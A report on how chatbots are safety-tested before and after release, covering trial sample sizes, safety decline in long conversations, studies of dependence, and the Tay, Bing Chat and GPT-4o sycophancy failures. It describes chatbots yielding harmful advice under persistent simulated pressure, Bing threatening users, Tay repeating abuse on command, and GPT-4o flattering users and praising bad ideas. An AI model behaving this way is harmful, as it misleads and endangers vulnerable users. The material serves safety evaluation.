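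Without the usual-care group, 206 cases would have looked normal for people with frequent suicidal thoughts. A committee reviewing the cases one at a time would probably have attributed most of them to the patients' existing illness. The size of the increase is uncertain because the confidence interval nearly includes no difference, and the difference in severe self-harm alone was not statistically significant. But the trial gives strong reason not to assume that a brief course of standard coping skills is harmless.

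When no single trial is large enough, researchers can pool several. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* found that 6.7% of participants in 13 groups that used an app got worse. Their odds of getting worse were 0.79 times those in the control groups, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 1.01. This is good evidence that the apps did not cause a large average increase in worsening, at least among participants the researchers managed to follow. However, rates of worsening varied a lot between apps, so the average could hide a harmful one.

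### The benchmark for new drugs

Drug regulators have a standard for how many people a company should study before selling a drug for the long-term treatment of a condition that is not life-threatening. The standard is guideline E1 of the ICH, an international body that writes common guidelines for drug development. It was issued in Europe as the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995). Under the guideline, about 1,500 people should take the drug, many only briefly. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months and 100 for at least a year.

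The six-month group is meant to reveal delayed harms that affect roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients, and to show whether common harms become more or less frequent over time. The one-year group is meant to reveal harms that take longer to appear. If none of its 100 members has a serious event, the guideline treats this as reasonable assurance, by the rule of three, that the true one-year rate is no higher than 3%.

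Under the guideline, a programme of this size is not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. A harm that affects 1 in 1,000 has a 22% chance of never appearing among 1,500 people, and a single case will seldom show whether the drug was responsible. For common harms, comparing 1,500 treated people with an equally large control group could reliably detect a rise from 5% to about 7.5%, but not to 6%. Regulators rely partly on reports made after a drug goes on sale to find harms that these studies miss.

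The guideline also lists reasons to study more people, including a concern that harms will appear late or get worse over time, a small or uncertain benefit, and a risk of adding to an already high rate of illness or death. All three could apply to a therapy chatbot. The guideline allows a smaller study if few people will ever need the treatment.

Guideline E1 does not apply to apps, but the statistics are the same for any product. The Therabot trial fell far short of the guideline's numbers, and the Ash pilot had 299 people, about a fifth of the guideline's total of 1,500. At 12 months, 185 people answered Ash's questionnaires, which is more than the guideline's 100, but some of them may have stopped using the app long before. Reaching 1,500 users would cost an app developer much less than a drug company, so cost is a weaker excuse for a small study, though careful follow-up would still be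 expensive.

### What a small trial without harm rules out

A small trial with no recorded harm is evidence of safety, but how strong that evidence is depends on the rate of harm in question. If a harm struck 1 user in 10, the chance of seeing no cases among 106 users would be about 1 in 70,000, so the trial effectively rules that rate out. The chance of no cases is 34% at a rate of 1 in 100, 90% at 1 in 1,000, and 99% at 1 in 10,000. The result therefore favours a rate of 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 100 by a factor of 2.6, but it hardly distinguishes 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, because both would usually produce no cases.

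An accurate claim for such a trial would be that none of 106 screened adults had this harm during eight weeks of monitored use, so its rate under those conditions is probably below 2.8%. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial cannot exclude a rate of 2.8%, which would mean 28,000 people harmed among a million similar users. *Missing data as data* makes the more general point that a zero count can show that something is rare, but not that it never happens, and only if people report truthfully.

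Researchers can pool trials that found no harm if the trials tested the same version on similar people and looked equally hard for harm. Ten such trials with 106 users each would lower the upper limit on the rate of harm to about 0.3%. If the safety property allows harm to at most 1 user in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 users with no cases to support that claim. One case among them would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the developer would need about 4,750 users in total, with no further cases, to support the original claim.

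## Testing long conversations and months of use

A study of 3,000 users can put an upper bound on the rate of a harm only for the amount of use those users had. If each of them sent a chatbot ten messages, the result does not cover someone who sends it 300 in one night or talks to it every day for a year. A study can last for weeks and contain only short conversations. Participants in the Therabot study had the app for eight weeks but sent it about 11 messages on each day they used it.

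Harm can build up within a conversation because a language model takes the earlier messages as input each time it writes a reply. If a chatbot agrees to a request it should have refused, that agreement becomes part of the input and can make the chatbot more likely to agree to the next such request. Warning signs may also be spread over many messages, so that a request that looks ordinary by itself is alarming given what the user wrote an hour earlier.

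Over months, the changes are mostly in the user. Someone may start taking every problem to a chatbot, feel distressed when it is unavailable, or see less of their friends. This can happen even if no reply breaks a rule, so reviewers who read transcripts for bad replies would not find it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests of single sessions miss harms that develop gradually, such as over-reliance and entrenched beliefs.

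### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards.

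The statement came out as the parents of a 16-year-old boy were suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT assisted in his suicide, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) describes an earlier lawsuit concerning an adolescent who reportedly became attached to a Character.AI chatbot over several months. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot failed to steer the adolescent away from talk of suicide. These are allegations, and individual cases cannot show how often safeguards fail, but they give testers a reason to test more than the first few messages.

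In May 2026 OpenAI announced changes meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that becomes clear only over time. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

The announcement gives no absolute rates, so readers cannot tell how often ChatGPT still fails. If "improved by 50%" means that the share of safe responses grew by half, it could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Because the share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 67% or lower, and the share for harm to others must have started at 86% or lower. If OpenAI instead meant that failures fell by half, these limits do not apply.

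Even if OpenAI had published the rates, they would need careful interpretation, because the company ran the tests itself and designed them to be difficult. ChatGPT probably fails less often in ordinary conversations. OpenAI did give an absolute figure for an earlier version of ChatGPT, which it considered more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. A rate of 95% cannot rise by half, so the two sets of results probably come from different tests or scoring methods.

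Risk can also emerge across separate conversations. To address this, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes about worrying things a user has written before. A model writes them only in rare, high-risk situations, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time. Safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm, again with no absolute rates given. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes. The changes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, not problems such as delusions and dependence on the chatbot.

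### More replies or worse replies

A long conversation is more likely than a short one to include an unsafe reply, even if the chatbot's replies never get worse, because it contains more replies. In the same way, a study with more users is more likely to record a rare harm.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a chatbot's replies is unsafe, independently of the others (all numbers here are invented). The chance of at least one unsafe reply is then about 1% in a conversation with 10 replies and 18% in one with 200. If a second chatbot has the same failure rate for its first 50 replies but fails in 1 reply in 100 after that, the chance is still 1% for 10 replies but rises to 79% for 200. A tester who holds only ten-reply conversations could not tell the two chatbots apart. The tester would have to hold long conversations and record the failure rate at each point in them.

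### Three simulation studies

Three studies from 2026 used language models to play the user, which let the researchers run many conversations without putting anyone at risk. All three found that safety declined as conversations went on.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called SIM-VAIL. The test uses 30 simulated users, each combining one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression, mania or psychosis, with one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, making 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten turns (a turn is one user message and one reply), or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed.

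Another model rated how concerning each reply was, on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings rose as conversations continued, most steeply when the simulated user had symptoms of mania or psychosis. In some conversations, though, the ratings stayed low throughout, and in others they rose and then fell.

The simulated users were trying to provoke a failure, so their growing pressure could have caused part of the rise. To check whether the chatbots' own earlier replies also mattered, the team replaced the first reply in a conversation that scored at least 7 with a safer one, then continued both the altered and original versions from that point. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning in the altered version, and the difference lasted at least five turns. This is good evidence that one bad reply makes further bad replies more likely, and that a safeguard which catches the first can also reduce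 later risk.

In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) created 50 virtual patients and had each talk to three chatbots (DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) for up to 20 turns. They recorded the first time a chatbot crossed a boundary, for example by promising that nothing would go wrong, taking on the role of a therapist, or presenting itself as the user's main support. About half of the breaches were unconditional reassurances, and approval of self-harm was less common.

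In one version of the test, the patient followed a fixed plan that became gradually more demanding. The chatbots crossed a boundary in 87% of these conversations, on average at turn 9.2. In the other version, the patient adapted each message to weaknesses in the previous reply. The rate was almost the same (88%), but the first breach came at turn 4.6 on average. How soon a chatbot fails depends heavily on how the user behaves, so a fixed number of turns is a poor definition of a "long" test. The hardest requests also came later in the fixed plan, so they may explain the late breaches in that version more than the length of the conversation does.

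Salmani and Lewis ran by far the longest conversations. They gave a simulated user one of two harmful aims, to get medical advice that should come from a professional or dangerous information about weapons, and had it persist after the chatbot refused. The same model played both the user and the chatbot. Depth counts both speakers' messages, so "depth 11" is the chatbot's sixth reply and "depth 101" is its 51st. The table gives the share of replies that an automatic classifier labelled safe.

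| Model | Simulated user's aim | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In every row, at least two-thirds of the total fall in safety had happened by the sixth reply. For these models, a six-reply test would have caught most of the fall, while a single-message test would have missed it. But safety kept falling after the sixth reply, so a six-reply test would still have overstated how safe the models were in long conversations.

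Salmani and Lewis do not conclude that length alone caused the decline. A longer conversation also contains more user messages and more of the chatbot's own concessions, and their experiment did not separate these. The simulated user's messages tended to look safer over time while the chatbot's replies got worse, so harsher wording from the user is an unlikely explanation. But the classifier may have missed indirect harmful requests. It also saw the earlier conversation, which may have affected how it judged later replies.

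### How realistic the simulated users are

In the SIM-VAIL study, 27 clinicians gave 488 exchanges an average realism rating of 4.15 out of 5 and judged only 1% clearly artificial. These ratings are better than the mixed ones that clinicians gave the simulated users in the study by Bentley and colleagues. The ratings do not measure how often real users behave like this, though, since a believable exchange can still be rare.

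The simulated users in all three studies were also unusually persistent. Most people who are refused something dangerous probably don't ask another 50 times, although a few people in a crisis may return to the same subject for hours. Simulated users who keep pressing for a failure are likely to make systems look worse than they are. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite problem with simulated customers, who were too cooperative and made systems look better than they were.

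Results can depend on which models simulate the user and judge the replies. In the SIM-VAIL study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02, where 1 means no concerning behaviour. Its score rose to 1.9 when the team replaced Anthropic's models with OpenAI's GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge. That was still better than the second-best chatbot's 3.02 in the original test, so the change affected Claude's score more than its ranking.

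These studies are therefore more useful for finding faults and comparing versions than for predicting how often the public will encounter failures. The models tested are also behind the best current ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that newer versions were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude's score shows that a decline within ten turns is not inevitable. They tested the models without the instructions, filters and memory of a finished product, which could make it safer or less safe.

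### Trials lasting weeks

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. They did not randomly assign how much people used it.

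People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the study, socialized less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the team adjusted for their starting scores. This is only a correlation. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have used the chatbot more.

The randomized comparisons found small differences. When time spent was held constant, people assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. However, people with a voice chatbot used it for longer, so holding time constant removes any effect the voice had by encouraging longer use. Personal topics led to slightly more loneliness than freely chosen ones, but less dependence.

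The study had no comparison group without a chatbot. Participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also socialized less, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), adds that the team first measured dependence at the end of week one, so the starting score includes any dependence that developed in the first few days. Participants used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

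*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 model to make five versions of the chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned the version, the subject (emotional or political), and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions.

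At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones on a 100-point scale. By the 20th session the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and liked the formal ones more than they had at first. A developer who tested for a single day would have overestimated how much users would later enjoy the relationship-seeking versions.

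Meanwhile, participants grew more attached, reporting more sadness when conversations ended as the month went on. The increase was larger with the relationship-seeking versions, though much of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Those who had used a relationship-seeking version also scored about 6 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. A separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session showed no clear difference of this kind a month later, so a one-session study would have missed the effect.

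Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a formal one, one additional person would show this pattern. They based the classification on trends in ratings over a month, and it is not a diagnosis of addiction.

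The relationship-seeking versions did not change emotional health on average, and the confidence interval excludes an effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. People assigned to discuss emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. These results suggest that a few minutes of use a day over four weeks does not cause large average harm. But the team monitored participants' welfare continuously, and an average over the general population can hide serious harm to a few vulnerable people.

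Other trials have had mixed results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that among the trial's 183 participants, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and that four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. With about 90 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more in final scores, or somewhat less after adjusting for starting scores, so this one could easily have missed a small effect.

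A chatbot's style may matter more than whether people use one at all. In a three-week trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants discussed personal problems every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. Flattering advice made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding over time. By contrast, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found some benefits in a six-week trial of an app designed to improve well-being.

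### Months and years

Few studies have followed chatbot users for longer than six weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters and other personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People whose social use of chatbots remained heavy had slightly lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person.

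This result is consistent with chatbots replacing human contact, but it is weak evidence that they do. The researchers did not randomize anything, and they lost almost two-thirds of the original group. They also measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they cannot tell which changed first. Someone who becomes depressed may withdraw from friends and then talk to a chatbot more.

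The study also found that people's reasons for using chatbots change. Among the 331 people who were still using them at follow-up, the number who described some kind of companionship rose from 173 to 217. A safety result for how people use a chatbot in their first week may therefore not cover how they use it a year later.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied established users without waiting years, by taking AI assistants away from them rather than giving a chatbot to new users. The 625 participants already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 web addresses.

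Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also had more in-person contact. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Some participants said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

The effect was larger in people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but was unrelated to how much time they spent on it each day. Fang and colleagues had found worse outcomes in heavy daily users, so the two studies' results differ on which kind of exposure matters. Neither study randomized exposure, so people who opened a ChatGPT account early may differ from later users in other ways, and heavy users from light ones.

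The trial has other weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers expected. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end of the main trial, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Everyone had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. Even so, it is the best evidence so far that ordinary, practical use of a chatbot can slightly reduce contact with other people.

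The table separates what each of the four main studies tested by random assignment from what it only observed.

| Study | Length | Randomly assigned | Only observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Text or voice; topic | Time spent with the chatbot |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warmth of the chatbot; topic; memory | Difference between one session and a month of use |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks, then 2 weeks of follow-up | Two weeks or one day without AI | Daily use; years of use |
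| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | Nothing | Intensity and purpose of use; time with other people |

### A procedure for testing long conversations

A developer should base the conversation lengths in a test on real use, such as logs from an earlier version or a limited trial. The developer should consider the share of messages that come from long conversations, not just the share of conversations that are long. Suppose 99% of conversations contain 10 messages and 1% contain 500. The long ones account for about a third of all messages, but a random sample of 100 conversations would include only about one of them. Testers should therefore deliberately add more long conversations, including some as long as the longest on record.

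Testers can find out whether length itself weakens the safeguards by putting the same risky message at different points in a conversation. They could send it as the first message, after 10, 50 and 200 messages, and at the longest length in the logs. They should repeat this with three kinds of earlier conversation: a harmless one, one in which the user has gradually revealed distress, and one in which the chatbot has already given way on something smaller. If failures increase even after harmless conversation, length is probably a cause. If they increase only after the chatbot has given way, the developer should concentrate on catching the first bad reply.

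The test should use the finished product, with its filters and memory switched on, and should include risks spread over several conversations. It should also continue after the first failure, because a chatbot that recovers on the next turn is less dangerous than one that keeps getting worse. Simulated users can hold most of these conversations, but people should hold some so the developer can check whether simulated users give similar results.

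To show with 95% confidence that a risky message at a given point in a long conversation leads to an unsafe reply less than once in 1,000 times, testers need about 3,000 conversations of that length with no failures. 3,000 replies from 50 long conversations would not be enough, because replies in the same conversation are not independent.

If testing long conversations is too expensive, the developer can limit conversations to the longest length it has tested. Microsoft limited the length of Bing Chat sessions in 2023 after long ones went wrong. But users can start another conversation immediately, so a limit does not deal with risks that carry over between conversations.

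### Following users past the novelty

A trial of longer use should continue until its results no longer depend on novelty. The developer can plot weekly use and satisfaction and continue until both have been level for several weeks. Four weeks was too short in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. When it ended, the gap in engagement between the warm and formal versions was still shrinking by about 0.36 points per session, and at that rate it would have taken about 11 more sessions to disappear.

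Researchers should measure loneliness, contact with other people and dependence before anyone uses the product, repeatedly during the trial, and after access ends. They should also ask what people did with the chatbot's advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research in which people reported following AI advice about health, careers and relationships after a single 20-minute conversation. All participants should receive the follow-up questions, including those who stopped using the product in the first week.

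To find out whether heavy chatbot use causes harm, researchers have to randomize the amount of use. They could limit some participants to 10 minutes a day and others to an hour, then compare the two groups, including everyone regardless of how much they actually used the chatbot. A third group without the chatbot would show how much loneliness changed for other reasons. Pushing anyone to use a chatbot for several hours a day would be unethical, so researchers can test the heaviest use only by asking people who already use one that much to cut down. They should offer those people support, because some may find losing access distressing.

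A developer cannot observe two years of use before releasing a new product, but it can recruit a group of early users at release and follow them for as long as the product is on sale. These people will have used the product longer than almost anyone else, so harms that take months to develop should appear among them first, provided the group is large and varied enough to include the people at risk.

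## Choosing pre-release tests for a public chatbot

Some harms take months to appear, but a developer has to decide on a release before then, using the tests it has run. Three chatbots passed their makers' tests and then misbehaved in public within days. Microsoft's Tay posted racist messages on Twitter in 2016, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, and an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with bad ideas. Microsoft and OpenAI both published accounts of what they had tested and what they missed. These accounts are worth comparing with what journalists found, because the companies were explaining their own mistakes.

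### Tay

Tay was a Twitter chatbot for young adults that was supposed to get "smarter" as more people talked to it. Microsoft says in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that it ran user studies and stress tests before the launch. The company also had experience with XiaoIce, a chatbot already in public use in China, and hoped Tay would repeat XiaoIce's success.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay began tweeting on Wednesday 23 March 2016, and the company shut it down early on Thursday, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's AI Twitter bot goes dark after racist, sexist tweets* (2016). The trade publication eWeek reported that the account posted more than 96,000 tweets. That is over 4,000 an hour, far too many for a few employees to check before they went out. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst, including a call for genocide.

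Microsoft blamed Tay's offensive tweets on "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, many of the worst tweets seem to have come from a "repeat after me" function, which let users put their own words into Tay's posts. An employee who typed a slur after that command would have quickly found the problem. XiaoIce's record was little help because it came from different users in another country.

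Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent, and it did not repair and re-release the chatbot. On 30 March, it accidentally put Tay online during testing, according to another entry in the AI Incident Database. Tay tweeted about drugs, then got stuck repeating a request to slow down, which appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took Tay offline again. The software under test was evidently still connected to the public account.

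### Bing Chat

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes much more testing for Bing Chat, a chatbot built into the company's search engine. It says that work on the underlying model, GPT-4, began in late summer 2022 with red teaming, in which experts try to make a system produce harmful replies. Another team then attacked the Bing features over numerous rounds, while other testers looked for weaknesses without attacking. Microsoft also had a chatbot play the user in simulated conversations and used GPT-4 to label harmful content in the results. The document dates from April 2023, so some of these measurements may have come after the launch.

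Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group on 7 February 2023. About a week later, it reported in *The new Bing & Edge* (2023) that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into a tone its designers had not intended. This was probably because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because it sometimes copied the user's tone. People were also using Bing for "social entertainment", which Microsoft had not fully foreseen, and a few sessions lasted two hours. In extended conversations, Bing made threatening comments and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him.

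Microsoft's new safety measures covered attempts to bypass the safeguards, harmful content, and claims the search results did not support. A declaration of love fits none of these categories well, so more simulated conversations scored the same way might not have revealed the problem.

On 17 February, ten days after launching the new Bing, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. Only about 1% of conversations had contained 50 or more messages. Microsoft began to relax the limits a few days later, and said in *The new Bing and Edge* that internal testing would not typically find such long sessions. This is hard to believe for sessions of 15 questions, since one employee could ask that many in half an hour. It is more believable for unexpected uses, because someone testing a search engine may not think to treat it as a companion.

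Microsoft had also received a warning. It had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported that on 23 November 2022, 76 days before the launch, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know which product they meant.

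After the launch, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Yet *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (The Star, 2023) reports that the company had spent months adjusting its models to fix disturbing replies. If both accounts are right, some employees were working on a problem that Parakhin did not know about. The chatbot in India ran on an older model, so the complaints about it could not show that the new one would behave the same way, but they were a good reason to check.

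### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's failure concerned sycophancy, which means excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that an update to ChatGPT went through:

- Offline evaluations gave the model fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding, and also covered its personality.
- Experienced employees talked to it and judged whether it behaved as it should, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check".
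- Safety evaluations looked mostly for harm that a malicious user could do, but also covered questions about suicide and health.
- An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old one.

The offline results were generally good, and users in the A/B test liked the update. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. The company released the update because of the positive user feedback and later called that decision wrong.

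For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about the new version's sycophancy. This suggests that the warning was clearer than OpenAI describes, since the company says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI had a warning from its own experts and gave more weight to the A/B test.

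OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained right away. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving acceptably, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

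The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

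### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release, even when the only evidence was its testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on an offline test of sycophancy, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, a fall of 64%. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a training signal, so the model could have learned to score well without becoming much less sycophantic. The similar fall in real conversations makes this less likely, although the same kind of scorer may have produced both results. The card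 gives only the relative change in real conversations, so it does not show how common sycophancy remained.

OpenAI reported that an October 2025 update, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the model did at least as well as its predecessor across the safety evaluations and improved on emotional reliance in a set of tests for users under 18.

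### Three kinds of missed failure

Each of the three products failed in two ways. The table sorts these six failures by what could have revealed them: a laboratory test, only real or hostile users, or only large numbers of users.

| Failure | What it took to find it | Warning the company had | A test that could have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay repeated abuse on command | A laboratory test | None known | Try every command with abusive text |
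| Twitter users worked together to provoke Tay | Real or hostile users | None known | Pay outsiders to embarrass the chatbot |
| Bing's tone changed in long sessions | A laboratory test | Complaints from India | Hold conversations of 15 questions or more |
| People used Bing for entertainment | Real or hostile users | None known | Give a few hundred people access without set tasks, and read their conversations |
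| GPT-4o praised bad ideas | A laboratory test | Testers' doubts | Ask for opinions on plans that are clearly bad |
| Some ChatGPT users had mental health crises | Large numbers of users | Strange emails in March 2025 | Search a large sample of conversations for signs of distress |

A fair standard for judging a company is whether it had a reason to run a test before the failure, since it is easy to say afterward that the test would have caught it. OpenAI clearly had a reason to test for sycophancy, because its own rules discouraged it and a competitor, Anthropic, had developed a test for it in 2022. The forum complaints about Bing gave Microsoft a reason too. The case against Microsoft is weaker for Tay, since no earlier complaint is known, but its engineers must have known about the repeat function.

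Employees cannot easily stand in for hostile users, who are numerous and learn from one another. Once one Twitter user had found the repeat function, thousands could copy the trick within the hour. It is also hard for employees to stand in for ordinary users, who have purposes that the designers never thought of. But once developers learn of a new use or attack, they can add it to their laboratory tests and easily repeat it for every later version.

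Unlike the other failures, the crises would probably not have appeared in a small trial. Suppose the chatbot makes a crisis worse for 1 user in 100,000 (an invented rate). An A/B test with 10,000 users would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such person, while 500 million users would include about 5,000. A larger trial helps only if the developer also looks for signs of a crisis, because ratings and usage figures do not measure them.

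### How satisfaction can rise while safety falls

People rate a chatbot's reply when they read it, before they know the results of following it. Someone with a poor business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, then lose money on it a year later. Someone whose delusion a chatbot has just confirmed may be among its most satisfied users.

Averages can hide harm even when the people affected object. In an invented example, 70% of 1,000 users approve of the old version of a chatbot. A more flattering version raises approval to 74% among 990 of them but harms the other 10, who all rate it badly. Overall approval still rises to about 73%. Similarly, when Microsoft described Bing's trouble with long sessions, it reported in the same post that 71% of the ratings on Bing's AI-powered answers were positive.

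Training on user satisfaction makes the problem worse, because the model learns to produce whatever people rate highly. Suppose a training system compares two replies to a bad business plan. It scores each reply by combining the main signal, which rewards accuracy among other things, with a prediction of how users would rate the reply. The scores are again invented.

| Reply | Main signal | Users' rating | Total if ratings count for 0% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
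|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

When users' ratings carry no weight, training favours the frank reply. At a weight of 40%, it favours the flattering one, although the main signal still scores the frank reply higher. With these scores, the switch happens once ratings count for more than a third. The developer would see the average rating go up and could easily mistake this for an improvement.

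An A/B test can then add to the effect. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI tested several versions of the April update on users, who preferred the replies of the version it chose and were more likely to come back to it daily. If the versions differed mainly in how much they flattered, this procedure would tend to pick the most flattering. Frequent return can mean that a chatbot is useful, but it is an ambiguous sign, because some participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

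The pressure continued after OpenAI had fixed the worst of the problem. Some users found GPT-5 colder than its predecessor. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A developer under this pressure should set a separate limit for each kind of harm and not accept higher user satisfaction as a reason to exceed any of them.

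### The case for learning in public

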